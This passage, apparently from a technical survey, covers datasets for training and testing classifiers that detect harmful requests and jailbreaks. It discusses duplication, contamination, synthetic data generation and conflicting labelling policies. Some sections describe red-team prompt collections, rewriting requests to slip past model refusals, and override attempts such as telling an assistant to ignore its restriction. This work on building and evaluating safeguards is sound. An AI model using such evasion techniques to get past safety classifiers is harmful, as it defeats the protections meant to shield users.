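Some collections already store parts of such a record. *RTPB2026*, a collection of red-team prompts, includes a source address or internal origin and a timestamp. Others give only a general description, and descriptions of the same dataset can conflict. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares models that judge the safety of answers, describes the jailbreak dataset WildJailbreak as prompts mined from production conversations. Röttger (2025), in *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, lists it as written by models that were given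 example prompts and jailbreak techniques. Both descriptions could be partly right if real users supplied the techniques and models wrote the prompts. But a developer who relied on the first description might record all the prompts as human-written.

### What reviews of open datasets found

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. They started with a public list of 44, added 51 that other people suggested, and found 49 more by following references. For each dataset they recorded 23 pieces of information, including whether people, machines or both had written it, and whether its entries were original, taken from older datasets or a mixture.

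In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets (23%) included entries from older ones. In 2024, 34 of 59 did (58%), and ten of those contained nothing else. A developer who combines several recent datasets may therefore get fewer distinct examples than their combined size suggests.

About half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them. Very few contained natural conversations with language models. Of the 102 datasets published since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of machine-written prompts or questions, most often from a version of GPT-3.5. English was the only language in 113 of the 144. Fifteen had no stated licence, and another 15 had a licence that forbids commercial use, so a company may be unable to use them.

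Most of these datasets were not training sets for classifiers. Their creators intended 112 of them only for evaluation, and the review also covers subjects such as social bias and moral values. The percentages therefore describe the open datasets available to a developer, not the data used to train any particular classifier.

Röttger and colleagues also looked at which datasets companies used to test 29 leading models before release. Sixteen of the releases reported safety results, and 11 of those used undisclosed data. Only 14 open safety datasets appeared in the releases, and six of them appeared just once. The most common, appearing in eight releases, was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

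More recent counts are larger but use different criteria. Röttger's online catalogue, which continues the review, listed 149 datasets in April 2025. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) counted 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, 165 of them only in English. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 under a broader definition that includes privacy and AI ethics, and found that 66% did not explicitly state which risks they covered. A developer who reuses labels from such a dataset may not know what to enter in the policy field.

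### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests that researchers often use to test models, and many later datasets borrow from them. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured how much the 520 requests in AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench repeated one another. They used a small language model to turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings a and b:

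similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts have a similarity of 1. A request counted as unique if its similarity to every other request in the dataset was below a threshold. Because there is no generally accepted threshold, Golchin and Wetter tried values from 0.7 to 0.99 and applied the same test to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A larger dataset offers each item more possible matches, so they drew random GSM8K samples of the same sizes as the safety datasets. At a threshold of 0.85, the results were:

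| Dataset | Items | Unique |
|---|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | 520 | about 11% |
| GSM8K sample | 520 | nearly 94% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 84% |
| GSM8K sample | 200 | 96.5% |

Even at 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-duplicate, and at 0.99 more than 11% did.

The comparison with GSM8K probably makes AdvBench look somewhat worse than it is, because GSM8K problems usually run to several sentences, with different people and objects, while AdvBench requests are short instructions that often begin the same way. HarmBench also consists of short harmful requests but had far fewer duplicates, partly because it is smaller. How the requests were written may explain more of the difference. According to Röttger's catalogue, a single language model generated AdvBench's requests, whereas HarmBench's authors wrote theirs themselves.

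For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9. This left 207 requests from AdvBench but all 200 from HarmBench. About 32 HarmBench requests had a duplicate at 0.85, so none of those matches can have met the 0.9 threshold. Such an abrupt change is possible but surprising, and it makes the HarmBench figures less certain.

Golchin and Wetter also listed the most frequent words and phrases in the two datasets combined, which included openly alarming phrases such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft". They argue that real attackers rarely write like this. The list cannot confirm that because it does not show how often the phrases occur in live traffic, where some people do ask openly. But chat models that had refused nearly all the original requests answered most of the versions rewritten without the alarming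 phrases. A classifier trained on these datasets could learn the phrases as a shortcut.

### How test items reach training data

A test set is contaminated if some of its items, or close copies of them, were in the classifier's training data. This can happen unintentionally. According to Röttger's catalogue, BeaverTails takes its prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, and CoSafe contains BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4 expanded into longer conversations. A developer who trains on BeaverTails and tests on CoSafe may therefore be testing on expanded versions of the training prompts.

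Lineage tracing maps these connections as a graph, with datasets as nodes and arrows running from each source to the datasets that use it. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) built such a graph automatically for datasets used to train language models after their initial training, starting with 83 popular ones. For each dataset, language-model agents read the documentation, papers and code pages and listed the datasets its makers had used, leaving out those mentioned only for comparison. The agents recorded the evidence for each link and a confidence level. The system then matched informal names to specific datasets, discarded links whose source was newer than the dataset supposedly derived from it, and sent doubtful links to people for review. It repeated the process for every source it found, stopping at datasets that had no known source or dated from before 2020. The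 final graph contained 430 datasets and 971 links.

The graph helped Li and colleagues find test items that had passed through intermediate datasets. DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset contained 79.48% of the items in Omni-Math, a test of advanced mathematics, and Big-Math-RL-Verified contained 57.97%. A third training set, Caco-1.3M, did not use Omni-Math directly but drew on both of these datasets, and so contained 37.95% of the test. In all, they found leaks from five tests into 19 datasets.

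These leakage figures come mainly from mathematics data, so they do not estimate contamination in harmful-request classifiers. Mathematics datasets in the graph also had longer chains of reuse than general ones. But one of the five leaked tests was TruthfulQA, the safety dataset that companies reported most often in the *SafetyPrompts* review.

The graph also shows when a dataset includes the same material by more than one route. Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of the entries in open-instruct-v1, a collection of instructions, were redundant exact copies, because the collection had taken in an older dataset repeatedly.

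Lineage tracing can connect two datasets even when someone has rewritten every entry, making copies hard to find by comparing texts. But a link does not show how many test items ended up in the new dataset, since its makers may have used only part of the source. Comparing the texts can show how many did and can reveal copying that nobody documented, so developers need both methods.

The description of *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, a dataset made for a thesis, reports that on average more than 65% of the prompts in several popular red-teaming tools were also in the training data of the classifiers tested. This is the most direct evidence about jailbreak classifiers, but the description does not explain what counted as a match, so the share of exact copies is unclear. If a classifier caught 99% of attacks that were in its training data but only 60% of new ones,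 a test set with 65% overlap would give a measured recall of 0.65 × 99% + 0.35 × 60%, or about 85%.

To avoid this, the thesis removed prompts that overlapped with the training data of widely used classifiers. However, the resulting collection is public, so it remains independent only of classifiers not trained on it.

Contamination can also arise within a single dataset. Röttger's catalogue lists BeaverTails as having 333,963 conversations but only 16,851 unique prompts, about 20 conversations per prompt. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, the main part of the training data has 5,406 prompts and 537,477 rows, about 99 rows per prompt. If a developer split such rows at random, almost every test prompt would also be in the training data. Splitting them by parent example instead keeps all the rows for one prompt together, in either the training data or the test data.

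### Removing duplicates

A developer should remove duplicates after combining the sources but before dividing the data into training and test sets:

1. Make a copy of each text for comparison, convert it to lower case and standardise the spacing. Keep the original, because unusual characters or spacing may be part of a jailbreak.
2. Compute a hash of each copy, which is a short code that is the same for identical texts. Group the examples whose hashes match.
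3. Search the remaining texts for near-duplicates, first by wording and then by meaning.
4. Send groups with conflicting labels to reviewers instead of deleting anything automatically.
5. In each of the other groups, keep one example, preferably the earliest. Add the origins of the deleted copies to its record, along with the number of copies.

The origins matter because a classifier trained on either of two datasets has already seen any text that appears in both. The number of copies matters for estimating prevalence. If 300 users each sent the same jailbreak once, it accounts for 300 requests in live traffic, even though the training set needs only one copy.

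Comparing every pair of texts is practical for small datasets but not for large ones. AdvBench has about 135,000 pairs, while a collection of 105,000 examples, the size of Fomin's, has about 5.5 billion. MinHash, which Li and colleagues used to remove duplicates from a dataset of their own, makes the search by wording faster. It starts by breaking each text into overlapping runs of words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both:

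J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, "How do I kill the weeds in my patio" and "How do I kill the weeds in my lawn" each contain seven runs of three words. Together they contain eight different runs and share six of them, so J = 6/8 = 0.75.

MinHash applies a random hash function to all the runs in a text and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two texts have the same smallest result equals J. Repeating this with k hash functions estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k), or about 0.04 for J = 0.75 and k = 128. The developer can store the k results for each text and fully compare only the texts that share enough of them.

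MinHash can miss paraphrases, which is why the search by meaning is also necessary. It can use embeddings, as Golchin and Wetter did, but a suitable threshold depends on the embedding model and the kind of text. A developer can choose one by asking annotators to judge random pairs from each range of similarity. Suppose these judgements imply that a collection contains 1,522 pairs of duplicates:

| Threshold | Duplicate pairs found | Different requests wrongly matched | Duplicate pairs missed |
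|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 392 | 8 | 1,130 |
| 0.90 | 872 | 128 | 650 |
| 0.85 | 1,322 | 1,178 | 200 |

If the similarity threshold for removing duplicates is too high, many copies remain, which gives some requests too much influence on training and can inflate test results. If it is too low, the developer loses useful variation, including hard negatives. For example, "How do I poison the rats in my cellar?" and "How do I poison the guests in my cellar?" differ by one word but need opposite labels. Training needs to include both, so similarity alone should never be enough to delete one of them.

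Deleting training examples and separating training from test data call for different thresholds. In this example, 0.90 would be reasonable for deletion, because nearly half the matches at 0.85 are wrong. For separating the data, 0.85 would be better, because a wrong match only keeps the matched examples on the same side of the split, which does little harm, while a missed duplicate can inflate the test results.

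Large groups still need a manual check because matches can form chains. If texts A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. A long chain could connect requests that have little in common. When deleting examples, the developer can avoid this by requiring each deleted example to match the one that stays.

### Missing and private records

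Outside evaluators cannot compare a test set with training data that a company keeps secret. Lineage tracing does not solve this, because it depends on what developers disclose, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluators can write new prompts after the classifier's release, which rules out direct copying from the test set into the training data. The new prompts may still closely resemble older ones in the training data, and nobody outside the company can measure how closely.

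Public sources can also disappear. Solanke classed the GitHub repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale, along with 96 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Stale pages may still be online, but their owners are less likely to correct them and may eventually remove them. A developer who saved only a hash of a deleted post can confirm that a copy found elsewhere is identical but cannot restore the text. An archived copy preserves the text, although keeping it may break the source's licence or go against the wishes of the person who deleted the post.

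Companies may have complete records for private chat logs but be unable to publish them. They could still release the number of examples for each combination of source type, language, author type and label, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone. They could also compare an outside evaluator's test set with their training data and report the number of matches. Sharing hashes of the training examples would let evaluators find exact copies themselves, but not near copies, because changing a single word produces a completely different hash. Hashes also give short requests little privacy, since anyone can guess a likely request, compute its hash and check whether it is on the list.

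## Adding examples written by language models

Developers who cannot collect enough real harmful requests often have a language model write some. Real ones are rare, and the companies that hold them usually keep their logs private. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) points out that public collections do not cover attacks specific to one product, which may look harmless anywhere else. Writing harmful requests by hand is slow and can distress the writers, as *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes for subjects such as self-harm. With a language model, a developer can also generate examples for a new policy rule, or variants of a new jailbreak, without waiting for users to send them.

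Synthetic examples introduce a new kind of sampling bias because their content depends on the developer's instructions, the generator's tendencies and the filters applied afterwards. They are not drawn from live traffic, so they have no selection probability from which to calculate a sampling weight.

### From a written policy to a training set

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* starts from a "constitution", a plain-language description of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model wrote requests and answers for each kind of content, and Anthropic then had them translated and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. To limit unnecessary refusals, Anthropic also trained the classifiers on a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor.

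*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, applies the same idea to an open request classifier and describes the data in more detail. The pipeline has seven main steps:

1. The developers write the policy. Astroware's has 46 parts, of which 29 cover kinds of harmful request and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as education, programming and daily life.
2. They divide it into narrow subcategories, 2,940 in all. For each harmful one, they list the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses closest to it. Fire investigators, for instance, use much of the vocabulary of arson.
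3. A language model writes a harmful request and a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. An invented pair might be "How do I open my neighbour's garage without a key?" and "How do burglars open garages without a key? I want to secure mine." The generator also receives an existing request whose length and tone it should imitate.
4. Further prompts and programs vary the form, for example by adding role-play or changing the formatting. Astroware applied the same variations to both halves of a pair so that they would not predict the label.
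5. Language models translate the basic pairs into 46 languages.
6. Filters remove refusals, repetitive text and translations that soften a harmful request. Another model checks each example against the policy and rewrites those that have drifted from it.
7. A program assembles the release. It keeps each request, its twin and all their variants and translations on the same side of the split between training and test data.

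The release contains 1,259,451 examples, of which 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a policy boundary, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless requests. The boundary examples should stop the classifier from flagging a question about malware defence just because it mentions malware, and the ordinary ones should stop it from flagging everyday requests because of their tone or formatting. Almost three-quarters of the harmless examples are near a boundary, which is probably a much larger share than in live traffic.

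Pairing stops a classifier from using the topic to predict the label, but it may introduce another clue. Astroware wrote the harmless requests in its pairs from nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and forensic work. If harmful requests were rarely framed this way, a classifier could learn that a scholarly tone signals a harmless request. Astroware gave some harmful requests an educational or research pretext, which should weaken this clue.

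### False alarms in the two systems

Anthropic's first classifier system raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and its 2026 successor flagged 0.05% of requests. Training largely on synthetic data therefore need not cause many false alarms. However, both systems cover a narrow policy, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary requests involve anything close to these topics.

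The difference between 0.38 and 0.05 doesn't measure an improvement in training data, because the first figure covers additional refusals and the second covers all flags. The successor also has a different design. A low-compute classifier screens all traffic using the main model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

The smaller of HaloGuard's two versions caught an average of 90.5% of harmful requests across seven benchmarks and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of eight other open classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger version's false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

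This comparison cannot show that the paired examples reduced false alarms, because the other classifiers also have different base models, policies and training data. In addition, four of the seven benchmarks are test sets from collections that Astroware used to develop HaloGuard. It used the training portions of these collections (ToxicChat, WildGuard, Aegis and Aegis 2.0) as models of style and as a source of hard negatives. HaloGuard had its largest leads on two of these four benchmarks, ToxicChat and WildGuard.

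Astroware also checked 1,420 of the classifier's errors on English benchmarks against its own policy. It judged the benchmark's label to be wrong for 77% of the missed requests but only 3% of the false alarms, so nearly all the false alarms were real mistakes even by the developers' own standard.

False alarms were much more common on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages. The table gives the smaller version's results by language group, with the share of training examples in each group that were harmful:

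| Language group | False positive rate | Recall | Harmful share of training examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 22.1% | 99.7% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 98.6% | 25.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 98.0% | 27.7% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 99.0% | 26.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 94.2% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 91.3% | 30.1% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes this breakdown as an internal test. But the overall false positive rate, 23.9%, exactly equals the average of the rows weighted by the number of PolyGuardPrompts languages in each group. PolyGuardPrompts includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai, so the two worst rows probably describe just those two languages.

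The English row shows that language is not the only problem. False alarms in English rose from 4.3% on the seven benchmarks to 22.1% here, while recall rose from 90.5% to 99.7%. A lower threshold would raise both rates, but the two tests also contain different requests.

Astroware attributes the high false positive rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages partly to a shortage of harmful training examples in those languages. The last column does not support this. Harmful examples made up an even smaller share in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the false positive rate was about a third as high. It is also unclear why having fewer harmful examples would make a classifier flag more harmless requests.

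### Distortions in generated data

An early version of HaloGuard learned a shortcut from synthetic data. Astroware had asked the generator to translate only the harmful requests, so the classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Translating both the harmful and the harmless request in each pair reduced the problem without eliminating it. Any other trait found mainly in one class could become a shortcut in the same way.

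A generator's style could be such a trait. Astroware found that models tended to write about one length band longer than requested and to turn slang into formal prose when translating. If most harmful examples are synthetic and most harmless ones are real, length and formality will predict the label. Classifiers presumably rely on these cues, but the findings about style don't show that they do.

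There is better evidence that generated examples can cover a narrow range of topics. For example, a single model wrote AdvBench, which consists largely of near-duplicates. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), at Apple, trained a generator by rewarding it for examples that were difficult for their classifier. With some training methods, the generator's output quickly collapsed when the rewards did not vary enough.

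The same experiment produced wrong labels. Generated text usually gets its label from the instruction, so anything a model writes when asked for a harmful request is labeled harmful. Ilin and colleagues found that their generator received higher rewards for writing unsafe text when it should have written safe text, and for writing safe text when it should have written unsafe text. These examples were difficult for the classifier because their labels were wrong. Generators without this incentive should make fewer such errors, but the experiment does not show how many.

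*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a way to catch wrong labels in training data for a classifier that detects attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injections and requests to misuse tools. After a generator writes an example, a second model labels it, and the pipeline discards the example if the two disagree. A third model later repeats the check. These checks probably remove many mistakes, along with some borderline cases on which the models reasonably disagree, but they cannot remove mistakes that all the models share. The two models that checked the training labels also belonged to the seven-model panel that labelled the test data, so a shared mistake could count as a correct answer.

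Language models may also refuse to write or translate harmful text. Astroware lost between 5% and 20% of its harmful translations this way in a typical language, and more in languages with little training data. It first noticed the problem when a Swahili refusal entered the dataset as a harmless example. Such errors can also teach a classifier to use refusal phrases as a shortcut. Astroware now compares the embedding of each translation with those of 16 standard refusals and discards the translation if the similarity exceeds 0.72. In its checks, refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61.

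Removing refusals from the dataset does not restore the examples the generator refused to write. These are probably the most harmful ones, though Astroware reports only how many it lost. If a generator refused 5% of 800 mild requests and half of 200 severe ones, the dataset would lose only 14% of its examples, but the severe share would fall from 20% to less than 12%.

Filters can do similar damage. In a trial with Amharic, the model that checked whether translations preserved the harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations. Keeping this filter would have left almost only harmless examples in Amharic. Astroware turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

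### Difficulty and realism

Synthetic requests may state harmful intent more openly than real users do. Rashid and colleagues at Google built a pipeline to produce subtler ones for testing. A fine-tuned model divides a subject into three levels of topics. Another model searches for published documents on each topic and extracts the occupations, social groups and countries involved. A generator then writes requests from the point of view of those groups. They compared these requests with human-written ones and with "generic" ones that a model wrote from a simpler instruction.

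The table shows the share of self-harm requests that three unnamed classifiers passed as safe:

| Classifier | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |

A developer who tested classifier C only on the generic requests would find that it missed 2% of them, but it missed 40% of the human-written ones. Generic requests are not always easier to catch, however, since classifier A missed a slightly larger share of them than of the human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues did read the generic requests and found them less nuanced and less implicit. The instructions given to the model may be partly responsible, since those for generic self-harm requests asked it to act as a red-teamer testing a safety filter.

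The jump in classifier B's pass rate from 13.69% to 56.35% shows that the NodeSyn requests are harder for it to flag, but not that they are more realistic. Pass rates are a poor measure of realism because they depend on the classifier. The generic requests pass almost as often as the human-written ones with classifier B, but far less often with classifier C. Rashid and colleagues did not compare the NodeSyn requests with live traffic, which would have tested their realism directly. The human-written set may also be a poor substitute for chatbot requests, because it comes from a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums.

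Some of the passes may also have been correct. Reviewers checked that the requests were about self-harm, not that they were harmful. Many take the point of view of healthcare professionals or researchers, and a classifier should pass a nurse's question about supporting a patient. Suppose classifier B passed every harmless NodeSyn request and missed 13.69% of the harmful ones, the same share as in the human-written set. The share of harmless requests, h, that would produce its overall pass rate is given by

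h + 0.1369 × (1 − h) = 0.5635

This gives h = 49%. If about half the NodeSyn requests were harmless, the classifier would be no worse than before at catching the harmful ones.

The actual share is unknown. Four chat models gave answers rated harmful or risky to 10% to 25% of the NodeSyn requests and 2% to 16% of the human-written ones, so the NodeSyn set exposes more poor answers. But an answer could count as risky because it discussed self-harm without listing sources of help, even if the request was legitimate. The ratings came from a language model, and reviewers found errors in 8.6% of the 700 cases they checked.

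### Making generated data more realistic

One remedy is to use several generators so that no single model's patterns dominate. Ant Group gave each of 74 open models definitions of 160 kinds of harmful request and asked for harmful examples paired with similar harmless ones. In a second round, the models wrote variations on earlier examples. Ant Group kept about 1,000 examples of each kind, balanced across the generators.

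The resulting classifier did worse on data from other sources. The largest version had an F1 score of 96.95 on Ant Group's own synthetic test set and 91.29 on requests adapted from five public benchmarks. The drop in F1 understates the increase in false alarms, because F1 depends on the proportion of harmful examples, which was higher in the second set. The reported precision, recall and class sizes imply that the false positive rate rose from about 4% to 33%. The second set was difficult for other classifiers too, and Llama Guard 3's results on it imply a false positive rate of about 51%.

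It is unclear how much the 74 generators helped, since *SingGuard-NSFA* does not compare them with a smaller number. Training on both rounds of generated examples rather than the first alone raised F1 on the public benchmarks by 0.1 to 1.1 points, depending on the size of the classifier. The second round used synthetic examples as seeds, so this comparison does not measure the benefit of starting from real requests.

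Ilin and colleagues gave their generator existing examples to learn from. They fine-tuned it on examples that a small classifier found difficult, leaving out the hardest 20% as probable errors. They then had it write 10,000 new examples and continued training the classifier on them. The table shows the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) before and after:

| Test data | F1 before | F1 after | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
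|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| ToxicChat | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| HarmBench | 0.839 | 0.874 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

As used here, HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so its AUPRC is always 1. On ToxicChat, the classifier became better at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, but its F1 score fell by 0.11. The new examples may have shifted the classifier's scores so that the old threshold no longer suited them. If so, resetting the threshold on real requests could reverse the drop in F1. The comparison also does not show whether adding 10,000 more existing examples would have worked as well.

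Another approach selects or steers synthetic examples by their similarity to real ones. In Rad and colleagues' method, a generator writes a text whose embedding is close to that of a labelled example. A second stage rewrites examples to be less similar to the originals, while another model checks that the labels still apply. Texts too similar to the originals add little to the training set, while very different ones may no longer fit their labels.

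Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, used a model that tries to tell real requests from synthetic ones. They work at JPMorgan Chase and built classifiers for two of the bank's own applications. Their discriminator sees one real and one synthetic request, guesses which is which and explains its choice. Another model uses the explanations to revise the generator's instructions, and the cycle repeats. They compared this with data generated in a single pass, testing both on real requests labelled by people:

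| Task | Real test requests | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, Fence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Off-topic requests | 200 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Prompt injection | 581 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The off-topic result is less impressive than it looks because 154 of the 200 requests were acceptable, so a classifier that accepted everything would have a macro F1 of about 0.44 and an accuracy of 77%. The classifier from single-pass generation was hardly better than that, and the improved one had an accuracy of 76%. Even so, this is the most direct evidence among these studies that making synthetic data resemble real data helps, because the rest of the training procedure stayed the same.

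The largest measured gain came from adding real examples. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI by Markov and colleagues, adding production texts improved self-harm detection far more than adding a slightly larger number of synthetic texts. Newer generators may produce more useful synthetic examples. Real examples should go into both classes. If a developer adds real requests only to the harmless class, as Lakara and colleagues did, a classifier can separate the classes by telling real text from synthetic text.

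### Testing whether synthetic examples look different

A developer can measure how much synthetic examples differ from real ones by training a model to tell them apart. The comparison has to stay within one class, either all harmful or all harmless. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and that 90% of the harmful ones but only 10% of the harmless ones are synthetic. A model that detected harm perfectly but used no stylistic cues would predict origin with an AUC of 0.90. Within either class, its AUC would be 0.5, the level of chance.

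In Lakara and colleagues' work, all the synthetic requests were harmful and all the real ones were harmless. When they let the discriminator's instructions change along with the generator's, it gradually classified requests by whether they were safe instead of whether they were real, so they had to keep its instructions fixed.

For the harmless class, the test could work as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic harmless requests, matched by language and topic. Remove duplicates and any marks left by processing, such as different quotation marks.
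2. Split them into training and test sets, keeping all versions of one request together. If the generator imitated a real request, keep that request with its imitations.
3. Train a simple model on word counts and length, and a stronger one on embeddings, to predict which requests are synthetic.
4. Calculate the AUC on the test set. A value near 0.5 means that these models found little difference, and a value near 1 means that they could easily recognise the synthetic requests.
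5. Inspect the features with the largest weights in the simple model. If length explains most of the result, match the lengths and repeat the test.

The same steps apply to the harmful class, but there may be too few real examples for a precise answer. When there is no difference, the standard error of the AUC for m real and n synthetic test examples is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 200 of each, this is about 0.03, so chance alone could produce values between 0.44 and 0.56. With only 30 real examples, the range widens to between 0.39 and 0.61.

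Even if the origin model has a high AUC, the harmful-content classifier may not be using origin as a shortcut. If synthetic examples make up the same share of both classes, origin by itself does not predict the label. To test for the shortcut directly, the developer can use the origin model to rank real harmless requests by how synthetic they look, then compare the classifier's false positive rates along that ranking. If the classifier flags 8% of the most synthetic-looking fifth and 2% of the rest, and the topics are similar, it has probably learned something about the generator's style.

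The origin model can also help to choose synthetic examples. If it was trained on equal numbers of each kind and its probabilities are accurate, let q(x) be the probability that harmless text x is real. Then

p(x | real, harmless) / p(x | synthetic, harmless) = q(x) / (1 − q(x))

A synthetic request with q = 0.2 would get a weight of 0.25, while one with q = 0.5 would keep a weight of 1. Weighting makes the synthetic harmless examples resemble the real ones more closely, but it cannot add kinds of request that the generator never wrote. Weighting is riskier for the harmful class. A developer may have generated harmful examples because the real collection lacked them, and weighting would nearly remove those examples because they do not resemble the real ones.

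## Merging datasets with different labels and sources

Developers often combine datasets because no single one covers every kind of harmful request. The datasets may have been labeled under different policies, so that similar requests carry opposite labels. Even if every label is correct, the harmful examples may come mostly from some datasets and the harmless ones from others, which lets a classifier predict the label by recognizing the source instead of the harmful content.

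### One request, different labels

Suppose a user tells an assistant restricted to recipes to ignore that restriction and write a birthday poem. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which presents a family of open classifiers, lists "jailbreak" among its unsafe categories and defines it as an explicit attempt to override the model's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or its conditioning. The request fits that definition, even though the poem is harmless. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines an "attack" as an unsafe request that uses jailbreak techniques, so the same request counts as normal under its policy.

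Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2, which covers override attempts and nothing else, produces a third pattern:

| Request | Qwen3Guard | DT-Guard | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks outright how to forge a prescription | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Tries to override a restriction to get a birthday poem | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Tries to override a restriction to learn how to forge a prescription | Positive | Positive | Positive |

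A developer can avoid choosing between these definitions by giving each request two labels, one for harmful content and one for jailbreak wording. Qwen3Guard's positives are then the requests with either label, DT-Guard's are those with harmful content, and Prompt Guard 2's are those with jailbreak wording. However, someone has to reread any dataset that comes with a single label.

Failed jailbreaks cause a similar conflict. Fomin labels every attempt to extract a password in Mosscap as malicious, whether or not it worked. Qwen3Guard's policy applies the jailbreak category only to requests and classifies the answer by its own content, so a failed attempt is labeled as a jailbreak request with a safe answer. If a dataset has only one label per conversation, the developer needs to find out whether it describes the request or the answer.

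### Categories and strictness

Datasets also divide harms differently. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a benchmark called GuardZoo from nine datasets, some of which labeled examples only as safe or unsafe. They merged WildGuardMix's category for violence and physical harm with BeaverTails' category that covers both violence and aiding and abetting. Mergers like this left 19 categories. They then combined categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15. A developer can merge categories with a table that maps old names to new ones, but splitting a category requires someone to reread every example in it.

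Two datasets can cover the same harms and still draw the line in different places. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the application. In strict mode it counts controversial requests as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. These are the F1 scores of its largest version on five sets of labelled requests:

| Test data | Strict | Loose |
|---|---:|---:|
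| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Borderline requests are evidently often labeled harmful in Aegis but harmless in ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0 over seven benchmarks, using the better of two modes for each. Using either mode throughout would give an average of about 86, so choosing the mode separately for each benchmark adds nearly four points.

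Merging can also change a classifier's strictness, even when no labels conflict, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model more permissive, and it passed some borderline requests it had previously flagged. The developers used this effect to find controversial examples. They split the training data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half by varying the ratio, and had both models label the other half. They labeled an example controversial if the two models disagreed. The report describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples, which contradicts its earlier finding, so it may have the two descriptions reversed.

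### Relabelling under one policy

Annotators who share a written policy can agree closely. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three people with experience in security and access control judged whether 200 cases were lawful or forbidden under policies they could read, and all three agreed on 186. Harm is probably less clear-cut than permission, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement between datasets could come from differences in their policies rather than careless labelling.

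Mo and colleagues relabelled all 32,460 conversations in GuardZoo. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each judged every conversation and assigned categories to the unsafe ones. The three models' labels matched completely for 20,133 conversations (62%), and Mo and colleagues accepted those labels. Annotators from a data company judged the remaining 12,327. They had passed a qualifying exam and could consult the category definitions and examples from the original datasets.

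Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but they do not report that humans checked the labels on which the models agreed. They also do not report how many of the original labels changed, so readers cannot tell from GuardZoo how much the nine policies differed.

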